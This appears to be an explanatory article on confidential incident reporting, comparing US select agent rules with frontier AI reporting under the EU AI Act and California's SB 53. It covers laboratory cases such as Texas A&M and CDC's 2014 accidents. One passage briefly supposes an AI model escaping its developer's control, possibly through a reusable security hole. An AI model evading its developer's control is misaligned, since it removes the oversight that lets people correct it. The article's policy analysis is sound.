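# Confidential Incident Reports in Frontier AI Law and the Select Agent Precedent

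## What does it mean for an incident report to be confidential?

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, which an organisation must by law send to the government. Airlines and hospitals have filed such reports for decades. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens file them too, and since 2025 the companies that build the most capable AI models have also had to. In everyday speech, a report is confidential when the government keeps it out of public view. Two laws can both make reports confidential in this sense and still leave the organisation that files them in very different positions.

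Since 2002, US law has required laboratories to register if they hold a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on a government list of those that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. A registered laboratory must report the theft or loss of an agent, or its release from containment, to the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, run the program jointly.

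Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents, which are events that lead to death or another listed serious harm. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

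### The right to ask

A report becomes a government record once the government has it on file. People in all three places have a legal right to ask for government records, and confidentiality is an exception to that right.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets anyone, citizen or not, request any record from a federal agency. The agency must release the record unless it falls under one of nine exemptions, such as those for classified defence secrets and maps of wells. One exemption covers anything that another statute specifically withholds, so Congress can exempt a new class of documents without amending FOIA.

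California passed its Public Records Act in 1968. The California Supreme Court's *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court* (2026) restates the Act's two underlying principles, that access to information about public business is a fundamental right of every person in the state and that an agency claiming an exemption must show that it applies. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* (2023), other statutes add several hundred exemptions, such as one for strawberry marketing information, to those in the Act itself.

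In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives every citizen and resident a right of access to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The right covers documents that these bodies receive from outsiders, including an AI company's report to the Commission's AI Office. The regulation also lists the grounds on which they must refuse access.

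### Exemption and prohibition

A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse a request but does not, on its own, prohibit disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985), guidance for federal agencies, takes this principle from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions are not "mandatory bars to disclosure." The guidance also explains a limit on this discretion. FOIA exempts confidential business information, and a separate statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for a federal employee to release the same sort of information without legal authority, so an agency that lacks such authority must withhold it.

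California has the same split. Under the California Government Code's *California § 7921.500* (2021), exemptions "do not prevent any agency from opening its records" unless some other law prohibits disclosure. But under the California Government Code's *Government Code section 7921.505*, giving an exempt record to one member of the public waives the exemption, which leaves the agency little ground for refusing the next person who asks. Giving the record to another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential does not waive the exemption.

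European law fits the distinction less neatly. An institution "shall refuse" a document if disclosure would undermine public security, a company's commercial interests, or the purpose of an investigation, but this duty applies only once the institution has judged that the harm would follow. For commercial interests and investigations, an overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh the harm. The European Ombudsman (2025), who handles complaints about EU administration, classes public security among the absolute exceptions, which allow no such weighing. The Ombudsman's guide also describes a shortcut relevant to incident reports. Where legislation expressly makes a type of document confidential, an institution can usually presume that an exception covers every document of that type, without examining each one.

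SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records disclosure, while the select agent law prohibits disclosure. If Cal OES thought the public ought to read a report of a serious incident, public-records law would allow it to publish the report, though other rules, such as those on trade secrets, might prevent it. A CDC official answering a FOIA request has no such choice, because under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, no covered agency "shall disclose" under FOIA any notification of a theft, loss or release.

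### Secret from whom?

Even the American prohibition excludes only some audiences. An incident report has five possible audiences: the regulator that receives it, other government agencies, the legislature, other firms or laboratories doing the same work, and the public.

Other agencies often see much of what is reported in confidence. The select agent programme, for example, refers every reported loss to the FBI. Legislatures are also hard to exclude. FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and the select agent statute has a similar clause. Congress also receives a yearly summary of incidents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) covers the thefts, losses and releases of 2020 and cites the two 2002 acts that require it. The report became public because Judicial Watch, a conservative group that regularly seeks government records, obtained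 it through a FOIA request. The totals can therefore be released while the individual notifications stay secret.

In a records request, a rival laboratory or AI company counts as a member of the public, so a rule that keeps incident reports from journalists also keeps them from the people best placed to learn from an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with one another, with access limited to those who contribute. Details of how they train their models would go only to government. Incidents would include near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not.

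### Three separate protections

People use "confidential" loosely for three protections that the law can offer an organisation that reports an incident. The first is secrecy, which means the public can't see the report. The second is protection from punishment, which means nobody may use the report to penalise whoever made it. The third is anonymity, which means the officials who read the report don't know who sent it. A law can easily grant one without the others.

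Suppose a laboratory finds a vial missing from its freezer and files a loss report. Under the select agent statute, nobody outside government can get that report through FOIA, so the laboratory has secrecy. It does not have anonymity, because the programme knows which laboratory filed the report. It also has no protection from punishment. If the inquiry finds that the laboratory broke the regulations, the fine can reach $500,000 (or $250,000 for an individual), and the U.S. Code makes no exception for those who came forward.

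The law could instead exempt laboratories from fines for losses they report promptly, but require every report to be published online with the laboratory's name. A laboratory would then avoid a fine but still have to explain itself to its neighbours, the local paper and its research funders. Or the law could let laboratories report anonymously and require those reports to be published. The public could then read every report, but neither the public nor the regulator would know which laboratory had sent it.

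These differences matter because organisations withhold information for different reasons. Kolt and colleagues name several that apply to AI developers, including damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits and the risk that competitors will exploit what they read. To protect developers' reputations, they suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to other firms and outside experts, but not from copies that go to a government body able to keep them secure. To reduce legal exposure, they suggest a safe harbour, a rule shielding a company from liability that arises from its taking part. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so they presumably know this reluctance first-hand, and they also have an interest in seeing it accommodated. They don't measure how much information each concern leads developers to withhold.

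If they are right about what companies fear, though, keeping reports from the public can address only some of those fears. It should help a company that fears bad publicity, but it offers almost nothing to one that fears the regulator, because the regulator still reads the report.

### Two claims and a misleading number

Supporters of confidential reporting claim that organisations will admit more to officials if the officials keep the reports secret. Critics object that outsiders then can't tell what went wrong or whether the regulator did anything about it.

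Candour here means how many failures organisations report, how soon, and how fully and frankly. The two claims are compatible, because a secret system could draw in more reports than an open one and also let a regulator fail to act on them.

The obvious test is to count the reports, and on its own it doesn't work. The number that reaches the regulator is a product:

reports filed = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

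Suppose a laboratory has 100 failures in a year, notices half of them and reports 40% of those it notices. The regulator receives 20 reports that year and 40 the next. The laboratory may have become twice as dangerous, with 200 failures noticed and reported at the same rates. It may also be no more dangerous than before, if it had 100 failures again but reported 80% of those it noticed, or if better alarms helped it notice all of them and it still reported 40%. The regulator cannot tell which of these happened from the number of reports alone.

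Falling or low counts have the same problem, but it's easier to miss because low numbers look like good news. When APHIS announced the select agent programme's annual report for 2024, it wrote that registered laboratories were compliant overall and that none of the "small number of reported incidents" had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. APHIS may well be right about the risk, but the number of reports would also be small if laboratories didn't report their incidents.

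A reporting law can even lead developers to detect, and so report, fewer faults. Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to hand over safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This is a bigger worry for AI than for pathogens, because a missing vial shows up in an inventory, while a model's misbehaviour may show up only if someone has built a way to detect it.

To tell whether a rise in reports reflects greater candour or more incidents, an investigator needs a second source that doesn't depend on the organisation's willingness to report, such as inspections, audits, court records, leaks, or events too large to conceal. If reports of minor mishaps rise while deaths and outbreaks stay level, greater candour is the more likely explanation, though a run of luck would look the same for a while. The number of reports also measures only one part of candour, since it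 doesn't show whether a report arrived in an hour or a month, or whether it left out embarrassing details.

### Accidents and thefts

The select agent law covers at least two kinds of incident, releases and thefts, though most arguments about secrecy treat all incidents as one kind. *APHIS/CDC Form 3* defines a release to include both an escape from the main containment barriers and a worker's exposure on the job. A release is usually an accident, while a theft is a crime. APHIS and CDC tell laboratories to notify law enforcement of a theft or loss, and health agencies of a release.

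For accidents, confidentiality is more useful for encouraging candour than for keeping the details secret. The person who knows about a torn glove is often the person who tore it, and may say nothing if reporting it could bring disgrace or a fine. But publishing the lessons of the accident would help every laboratory that buys the same gloves, and would not help an attacker. One could withhold the worker's name and publish the rest.

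A full report of a theft describes where the material was, how the locks failed and what the police know, which is useful to the thief and to anyone planning another theft. Confidentiality may still encourage candour from a laboratory that is ashamed of its security, but it cannot persuade the thief to come forward. The public urgently needs to know that someone else has the material. These concerns favour announcing the theft early with few details, and publishing the full account later, if at all.

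Losses are hard to classify as accidents or security incidents, because a missing vial may be a counting error or the only trace of a theft. The report to Congress for 2018, which Judicial Watch obtained, records 193 releases, eight losses and no thefts, and the FBI found no criminal link in the losses. About 96% of that year's reports therefore concerned releases, for which security is the weakest reason for secrecy, but the statute's ban on disclosure covers all the reports equally.

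AI developers face a similar pair of events. A model can escape its developer's control, which looks like an accident, and an intruder can copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which is theft. The comparison is imperfect because an escaped model may have exploited a security hole that other models or human attackers could reuse, in which case a report of the accident would also be valuable to attackers.

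## What must laboratories report about select agents, and what stays secret?

Congress wrote the select agent law in the months after the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. Federal rules at the time, made under a 1996 anti-terrorism act, covered laboratories that shipped or received dangerous pathogens. A laboratory that only stored anthrax didn't have to tell anyone. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which became law on 12 June 2002, extended regulation to possession and use. It gave anyone holding a listed pathogen or toxin 90 days to notify the government.

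The act has two parts. The U.S. Code section on dangerous biological agents makes the health department responsible for agents that threaten people. The agricultural part, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, makes the agriculture department responsible for those that threaten animals and plants. Anthrax threatens both people and livestock, so it falls under both parts.

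Each half requires a national database of who holds which agents and where. Because that information would be useful to terrorists, each half also contains a secrecy clause. Congress backdated the health version to April 1996 so that it also covered papers laboratories had filed under the older rules. The clause is a security measure. Nothing in it concerns encouraging laboratories to admit mistakes, so any effect on candour is a by-product.

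### What a laboratory must report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), since amended several times, requires a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss to immediately notify law enforcement and either CDC or APHIS. It can do so by phone, fax or email. The laboratory must name the agent, estimate how much is missing and when it went missing, give the building and room, and list the police agencies it has told or means to tell. It must report even if it later finds the vial or identifies who took it. Within seven calendar days it must submit a completed APHIS/CDC Form 3. If a package of select agents hasn't arrived 48 hours after the expected delivery time, the intended recipient must notify the programme.

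Laboratories report releases in the same two steps, except that the first call goes only to CDC or APHIS. The laboratory describes how much escaped, for how long and into what surroundings, how many people may have been exposed, and what it did in response.

A release is either a worker's exposure on the job or an escape past the primary barriers, the sealed containers and ventilated safety cabinets in which people handle pathogens. The regulations count as exposure any "reasonably anticipated" contact through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes or lungs, even if nobody falls ill. A needle through a glove counts as a release. A spill that stays behind the barriers does not, and the agencies removed 32 such spills from their total for 2015.

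The statute Congress passed requires notice when an agent gets outside a facility's biocontainment area, which would be a serious event. The regulations also require notice when an agent escapes a cabinet or reaches a worker's skin, so they collect many near misses.

The rules also apply well beyond the 230 organisations that were registered at the end of 2024. A hospital or veterinary laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the find and then destroys or hands over the sample. It must also report a release if its staff handled the sample without protection before they knew what it was. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, unregistered laboratories filed 190 of that year's 273 release reports. But the rules mostly exempt scientists who hold very small amounts of a toxin, such as 1 milligram or less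 of botulinum neurotoxin.

Laboratories must give staff contact details for hotlines where they can report safety or security concerns anonymously, an option the law does not give the laboratories themselves. The inspectors general of the two departments run the hotlines. Few people seem to use them, since they have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015.

### What the secrecy clause covers

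The clause is subsection (h) in both halves of the law. Its five items differ in how much of a document officials must withhold.

| Record | What officials must withhold | Must they first find a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and transfer papers | The whole document, plus any information derived from it that identifies a particular laboratory, its location or its agents | No |
| The national database and similar compilations | The database itself, and site-specific details in any other compilation | No |
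| Any record that describes security | The portion on the safeguards at a particular site or for a particular transfer | No |
| Theft, loss and release reports | The whole document | No |
| Inspection reports | The portion that identifies a particular laboratory, its location or its agents | Yes |

Three of the five items mainly protect particular kinds of facts, such as where a pathogen is or what safeguards it. Officials can black out those facts and release the rest of the page. For theft, loss and release reports, the law protects the whole document, so officials can't release a report even with the laboratory's name removed. This applies to reports of needle-sticks as well as burglaries.

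Congress wrote the item on inspection reports more narrowly than this one. Officials may withhold identifying details from those reports only if they determine that releasing them would endanger public health or safety, though the wording could be read to apply this test to the laboratory's name and location but not to its agents. If an inspector finds that a laboratory has failed to train its staff, and an untrained worker is exposed a month later, the public can get the inspector's finding, perhaps even with the laboratory's name, but no part of the laboratory's own report of the accident.

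This item mostly protects information about accidents and counting errors. The absence of thefts in 2018 was not unusual, since the agencies told Congress they had received no reports of theft from 2008 to 2015.

The agricultural version matches the health version almost word for word. It adds permits issued before June 2002 to the first item, and its danger test for inspection reports concerns animals, plants and their products.

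### Who must keep the secret

The clause binds only federal agencies. It covers the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation, and any other federal agency to which one of them passes the information. It also covers federal agencies that run registered laboratories, and those that fund select agent work and receive the information from the laboratory they fund.

It does not bind states, cities or the laboratory itself, which may publish its own report. When a state university files a release report and keeps a copy, the state's public-records law determines whether a journalist can have that copy. This gap is sizeable, since state and local government laboratories made up 29% of registered organisations in 2024, not counting state universities.

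The clause prohibits the agencies it binds from disclosing information under FOIA, but not from disclosing it in other ways. Read literally, it would not stop a health secretary from calling a press conference about a missing vial. It does not restrict Congress's access, and it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from anyone entitled to it under another federal law or a treaty. Agencies must still release general security policies and summary statistics.

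Officials don't appear to have given this much weight. The programme's old FOIA page, the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*, simply reprinted the clause in its agricultural wording as the registry's policy on disclosure. That is weak evidence of how officials would act in an emergency, but it doesn't suggest they thought the clause left them much choice.

The clause also applies in court disputes over the government's refusal to grant someone access to select agents or to register a laboratory, so nobody can require the health secretary or the attorney general to reveal the protected information publicly. Agencies can share the information more freely within government. HHS's privacy notice, *SORN 09-20-0170*, allows CDC to share the registry's personal records with health departments dealing with an outbreak, and with federal or state agencies trying to keep select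 agents away from criminals.

### What Congress and the public get instead

Under the statute, when a laboratory reports a release and the health secretary finds that it threatens public health or safety, the secretary must take appropriate action to notify state and local health authorities, other federal authorities and, "if necessary, other appropriate persons (including the public)". The secretary therefore has to judge both whether the release is a threat and whether the public needs to be told. Outsiders can't use FOIA to check either judgement, because the laboratory's report is secret.

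This duty covers only releases, and the law has no equivalent for thefts, although the public arguably needs a warning more when someone has taken a pathogen on purpose. The laboratory must report a theft to the police, and the authorities then decide whether to announce it. Even for releases, the duty seems to have rarely applied. The agencies told Congress that none of the releases reported from 2003 to 2008 threatened public, animal or plant health.

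The agencies have not always been prompt with their yearly reports to Congress. The first report, dated November 2007, covered almost four years, and the report for 2014 is dated February 2016.

In December 2022 Congress strengthened this channel without changing the secrecy clause. The health secretary now has 72 hours after receiving a report of a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory to tell two congressional committees which laboratory it was and what happened, without compromising national security. The secretary must then tell them within 14 days what the department is doing about it. The yearly report must now describe the corrective action the department took and any gaps in how laboratories apply safety and security practices. Laboratories must also train people in the reporting rules, including those who only work near the agents.

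The 72-hour rule is the closest the regime comes to routinely naming laboratories to an outside overseer. It covers only federal laboratories, which were 13% of those registered in 2024. Congress can ask for details of an accident at a university or company, but it first has to know that the accident happened.

In their report to Congress for 2014, the agencies wrote that they were looking into releasing aggregate information to improve transparency. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced the first annual report for the public on 30 June 2016, 14 years after the act. Publishing it didn't need a change in the law, because the clause had never covered summary statistics.

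The edition for 2024 gives the number of losses and releases, the number of people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards (945), and the number of inspections, suspensions and referrals for punishment. It doesn't identify the agent involved in any release, and it lists typical causes, such as animal bites and torn protective equipment, without counting them. The agencies gave Congress more detail for 2015, in a table of releases by cause that included 26 failures of protective equipment and 11 needle-sticks or similar injuries at registered laboratories. A chart in one of the later reports that Judicial Watch obtained includes four escaped animals.

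### What the redacted reports show

In March 2017, John Greenewald Jr., who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, asked for all the reports to Congress since 2002. CDC (2017) replied within a month with 38 pages covering 2003 to 2015 and explained that it had redacted information under the secrecy clause.

The pages still describe specific incidents. Before 2007, a laboratory misidentified a virulent strain of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, so its staff handled it with inadequate precautions and three of them fell ill. Other laboratories couldn't account for infected mice, and investigators believed that cage-mates had eaten them or that staff had accidentally sterilised them with the bedding. In 2013 a laboratory lost a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, and the FBI found no criminal intent.

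A biosafety officer could learn something from each of these, and none would help a thief much. The agencies had evidently found a way to describe accidents without compromising anyone's security, which weakens the case for withholding every incident report in full.

Readers can't connect an incident to a particular laboratory, because the released text gives only descriptions such as "a veterinary medical teaching hospital" or "a federal government laboratory". According to the report for 2007, one unnamed organisation accounted for six of the year's 13 reports involving apparent breaches of the rules. People who lived near that laboratory, or were thinking of working there or funding it, would presumably have wanted to know which one it was.

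Readers also depend on the agencies' choice of categories. For 2013 the agencies told Congress of two confirmed releases among 199 reports of potential releases. For 2014 they wrote that 168 of 185 reports met the criteria for a release. The increase came mostly from a change in definition. In the earlier reports a "confirmed" release meant, roughly, that a person or an animal had been infected, whereas the later figure included every incident that met the regulatory definition. On the older measure the total for 2014 would have been about three. Someone with the individual notifications could recount them on a consistent basis, but the public has only the totals.

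### Penalties without names

Secrecy does not protect laboratories from punishment. On the health side, the department's inspector general investigates and imposes fines, which a laboratory can contest before an administrative law judge and then an appeals board. APHIS has its own enforcement staff for agricultural cases. The programme can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which stops the research. A laboratory with less urgent problems can volunteer to fix them under a supervised corrective action plan.

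A laboratory's own report can lead to all this. The agencies found apparent breaches of the regulations in nine of the 83 reports they received from 2003 to 2006, 13 of 71 in 2007 and four of 116 in 2008, and passed such cases to enforcement staff. A safety officer filling in Form 3 in those years therefore had some reason to worry that it would be one of them.

The report for 2008 contains the clearest example of a penalty. A routine annual test found brucellosis, a bacterial disease of cattle that also infects people, in a cow at a facility that was researching the disease. The cow belonged to an adjacent herd that was supposed to be free of it. The facility destroyed the animal, the two departments suspended the research, and APHIS's enforcement staff fined the facility $425,000, close to the $500,000 maximum. The text that CDC released doesn't identify the facility.

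The programme still reports penalties without naming the organisation involved. Its annual report for 2024 discloses only that it referred one organisation to APHIS's enforcement staff over its inventory and records. None of the five items in the secrecy clause mentions fines, so the clause doesn't make a penalty notice secret in itself. But a registered laboratory's identity is the sort of information that officials take from registration papers, and the clause bars them from releasing such information under FOIA.

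A penalised laboratory pays the fine and may lose months of research, but its reputation can remain intact unless the news gets out some other way.

### Changes since 2024

The government can change what laboratories must report by revising the list of agents, without amending the notification rules. In January 2024 the health department proposed amendments in the Federal Register (2024), including removing three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, from the list. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), published that December, finalized the changes to the list and left the other amendments for a separate rule.

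The select agent list that took effect on 16 January 2025 no longer includes *Brucella*, so a laboratory worker's infection with these bacteria has not been a reportable release since then. Eight of the 15 confirmed releases that the agencies reported to Congress for 2003 to 2013 involved *Brucella*, and at the end of 2024 its three listed species were the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC. Future totals may therefore fall for a reason unrelated to safety or candour.

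Another proposal, made by CDC in September 2026, would create an explicit duty to report immediately any select agent found in a place not registered to hold it. There have been at least 100 such finds since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. Typically a scientist had left and nobody took over the samples, or the label used an outdated name for the pathogen. Until now, laboratories have reported these finds on Form 3, which covers thefts, losses and releases. The proposal would move them to a separate Form 6. The comment period closed on 9 November.

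The summary doesn't address whether reports on the new Form 6 are secret. The blanket rule covers notifications of a theft, a loss or a release, and finding a forgotten vial is none of these. The agencies could argue that a Form 6 is registration paperwork, which the clause also protects in full. If that argument failed, a requester might be able to get individual discovery reports with the identifying details removed, which the law has never allowed for reports of a needle-stick.

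## Did secrecy make laboratories candid, or did it hide their failures?

Congress wrote the secrecy clause to keep information from terrorists, but the clause could also have made laboratories more candid. A laboratory has one less reason to withhold an accident report if it expects the public never to read it. If that effect was large, two decades of reports should show some sign of it.

### Reports rose and infections didn't

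The Federal Select Agent Program received 83 reports in the almost four years to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year, and 275 in 2010. The figures below come from reports to Congress. Judicial Watch obtained those for 2018, the programme published those for 2024, and CDC (2017) released the rest.

| Period | Reports received | Releases with a confirmed infection or illness |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to 2006 | 83 | 5 |
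| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 2 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 3 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 0 |
| 2013 | 219 | 2 |
| 2014 | 195 | 3 |
| 2018 | 201 | 0 |
| 2024 | 282 | 0 |

The agencies didn't count the same way every year. For 2008, they excluded 38 of the 154 forms they received because the incidents didn't meet the definition, but for 2009 they counted 30 such forms. A change of this size couldn't explain the whole rise.

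Three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant, published an analysis of the reports that CDC alone received from 2004 to 2010. The yearly number of reports rose from 16 to 269, according to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), a summary by an infectious disease news service. Releases led to 11 infections, but nobody died and none of the infected workers passed the disease on. Of 3,412 transfers between laboratories, one ended in a confirmed loss, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had apparently destroyed the sample.

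The reports to Congress for 2003 to 2013 list 1,325 possible releases. Thirteen of these, about 1%, infected laboratory workers, and two more infected animals. This percentage is a poor measure of danger, because it falls whenever laboratories report more trivial mishaps. The CDC officials calculated a rate of 1.6 infections a year per 10,000 authorised workers and compared it with 16 to 22 illnesses per 10,000 in other research and development. The comparison is biased in the laboratories' favour, because the figures for other research and development cover every kind of occupational illness.

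The infections are more useful as a check on the reports, because a sick worker is harder to overlook than a torn glove. Infections stayed between zero and three a year while reports increased about thirteenfold. The work also grew, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of high-containment laboratories registered with CDC more than tripled from 2004 to 2008. But the number of people CDC had approved to work with select agents rose by only about a quarter, so most of the increase in reports probably came from better reporting.

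Secrecy can't explain this improvement on its own, because the clause was in force throughout. Most of the jump came between 2007 and 2009. The CDC officials attributed the increase to outreach and to the agencies' January 2008 guidance on what to report. A month after that guidance, Texas A&M University agreed to pay a $1 million fine, following a very public scandal over two incidents it had failed to report. Laboratories may have started reporting because they understood the rules better, because they were frightened, or both. Perhaps neither would have worked without secrecy, but the numbers don't show that.

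Unregistered laboratories, mostly hospital and diagnostic ones, also account for much of the growth in reports. They filed at least 153 of the 275 reports in 2010. Registered laboratories deal with the programme every year, so their reports should have kept rising if secrecy had gradually led them to trust it. Excluding spills that stayed behind the barriers, they reported 80 releases in 2011, 90 in 2015, 66 in 2018 and 83 in 2024, although there are fewer of them than in 2015. Unregistered laboratories reported 122 releases in 2011 and 190 in 2024. In 2024 they accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release.

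### Laboratories that report nothing

From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered organisations reported no incidents. CDC worried that some were hiding incidents and asked the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to investigate. HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) reports on a survey of 21 organisations, chosen to represent a range of sizes and types.

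Seven of the 21 organisations had never reported anything, and told the inspector general that nothing reportable had happened. CDC's inspectors hadn't cited any of the seven for a failure to report, and the inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 were underreporting. This is only mildly reassuring, because the survey relied on the organisations' own accounts and the office that sent it also fines laboratories for breaking the rules. But the seven were small, averaging three laboratories each, compared with nine for those that had reported, so several may really have had nothing to report.

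Ten of the 21 respondents named an actual or potential obstacle to reporting, and eight of those ten mentioned fear of negative consequences. Five specifically feared punishment, and four feared damage to their reputation even though these organisations already had about as much secrecy as federal law can provide. One respondent wanted the programme to "decriminalize" reporting. Another pointed out that the same form covers thefts, losses and releases, so a laboratory reporting a needle-stick seems to be confessing to a crime.

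Eleven of the 21 organisations suggested making sure that reporting was nonpunitive and that staff knew it. The inspector general listed no suggestions for more secrecy, and five organisations wanted more transparency and accountability. CDC replied, correctly, that reports don't automatically lead to fines. But the inspector general's record of penalties includes a university that had reported its own unapproved experiments to CDC and cooperated fully with the investigation.

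Besides fear, the obstacles to reporting that GAO lists from the research literature include embarrassment, poor training, reporting lines that pass through several managers, and workers not realising they caught an illness in the laboratory. Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because nothing serious comes of them. Joseph Kanabrocki, who ran biosafety at the University of Chicago, suggested to CIDRAP that the programme treat occupational exposures separately from thefts and losses, which he thought would encourage reporting.

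### Texas A&M, 2006 and 2007

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. She cleaned the chamber afterwards and became infected. She had a doctorate in microbiology and long experience with tuberculosis bacteria, but no training in *Brucella* and no authorisation to work with it. CDC inspectors made a routine visit to the campus 13 days later but did not learn of the infection, because nobody there knew about it yet.

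She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had flu. She then remembered the *Brucella*, and in April a state laboratory confirmed the infection. She told the university, which didn't tell CDC. The same month, according to the Dallas Morning News (2007), three other researchers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent. The university didn't report that either.

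The cases became public because of a state records law. The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, had been requesting documents from the university since October 2006. In April 2007, the group found the *Brucella* case while reading documents it had obtained about something else. The university then notified CDC, a year late. CDC sent inspectors within days, and they found the Q fever results in clinical records. The public learned of the Q fever results in late June, when the group obtained more documents. The group accused officials of a cover-up in its press release *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*.

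On 30 June CDC ordered the university to stop all its select agent work. According to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, a spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, but he wouldn't list the agents it covered because of security concerns. Meanwhile, the website of a research centre affiliated with the laboratory listed foot-and-mouth disease, avian influenza and Rift Valley fever as the centre's focus.

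Eighteen investigators visited Texas A&M's biodefense lab in July. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarises their 21-page report, which CDC gave to the Sunshine Project and the Dallas Morning News. The investigators found experiments that CDC hadn't approved, three missing vials, and at least seven instances in which unapproved people had access to select agents. Inspectors had found none of this in their routine inspection the year before.

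The university admitted that it should have reported the *Brucella* infection sooner, but insisted that neither incident had threatened anyone outside the laboratory. Officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. They also came to doubt that the Q fever exposures had happened on campus. One of the workers had been employed in a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. CDC disagreed with the university.

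The university's doubts had some basis. In 2012, two select agent workers at other facilities developed antibodies to the same bacterium. The agencies noted that one worked with vaccine strains and the other treated large animals as a vet, and they told Congress there had been no confirmed releases that year. They may well have been right both times. But the individual reports were secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies had applied the same standard to both.

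In September 2007 the university offered to pay $10,000. Most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. In February 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million, the largest select agent fine at the time. Its new president, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed a large sum so that the research could resume sooner. She announced the payment at a press conference, but the inspector general's entry for the case identifies the university only as "A Texas University".

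Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that the $1 million fine would deter anyone. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) quotes him as saying, "I think the biggest deterrent, or the heaviest price, has related to publicity." He had an interest in thinking so, but the fine was small compared with the $570 million the university spent on research each year.

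The case is good evidence that secrecy doesn't guarantee candour. It isn't a perfect test, because Texas law gave outsiders a way to get the university's own copies, so its officials couldn't count on secrecy. But GAO blamed a culture of "reluctance to be open about problems", both inside the university and with the regulator, and secrecy from the public would do little to change that.

Other Texas institutions wrote accidents down even though their records were open. The Dallas Morning News asked several for their records, and the Sun Journal carried its findings. Texas A&M and three University of Texas medical institutions listed 58 exposures to infectious disease since 2002, including a needle-stick involving an anthrax-infected mouse. Two other institutions replied that they had no such reports.

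### CDC's own mistakes, 2014

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical meant to kill them and sent the material to other CDC laboratories, where people handled it with much less protection. The staff who sent it had no written procedure, had not confirmed that the bacteria were dead, and could have used a harmless strain instead. About a week later, a worker noticed bacteria growing on plates that should have stayed blank.

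CDC gave antibiotics to dozens of employees and announced the accident on 19 June, within a week of discovering it. Nobody fell ill. The office that regulates select agents is part of CDC, so APHIS inspected the laboratory instead.

On 11 July CDC published a detailed account of what had gone wrong and disclosed another accident. Its influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain, then sent it to an agriculture department laboratory in Georgia. Scientists there discovered the contamination after their chickens died, and told the influenza laboratory in May. More than six weeks passed before the news reached CDC's director, Tom Frieden.

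Frieden called the incidents unacceptable, closed both laboratories and halted shipments from CDC's high-containment laboratories. Outside advisers later concluded that CDC leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent.

News of the flu virus was held up inside one organisation, between laboratory staff and their superiors, and the delay had nothing to do with journalists or records requests. Dozens of people needed antibiotics after the anthrax accident, so CDC could hardly have kept it quiet. Still, the agency published an account of a select agent accident that identified the laboratory, and the secrecy clause, which restricts what agencies release under FOIA, didn't prevent it.

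### Live anthrax from Dugway, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, used to irradiate anthrax spores to kill them, then ship them to laboratories developing detectors and tests. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that spores it had received from Dugway were alive, and CDC learned of it on 22 May. The Defense Department made the problem public five days later.

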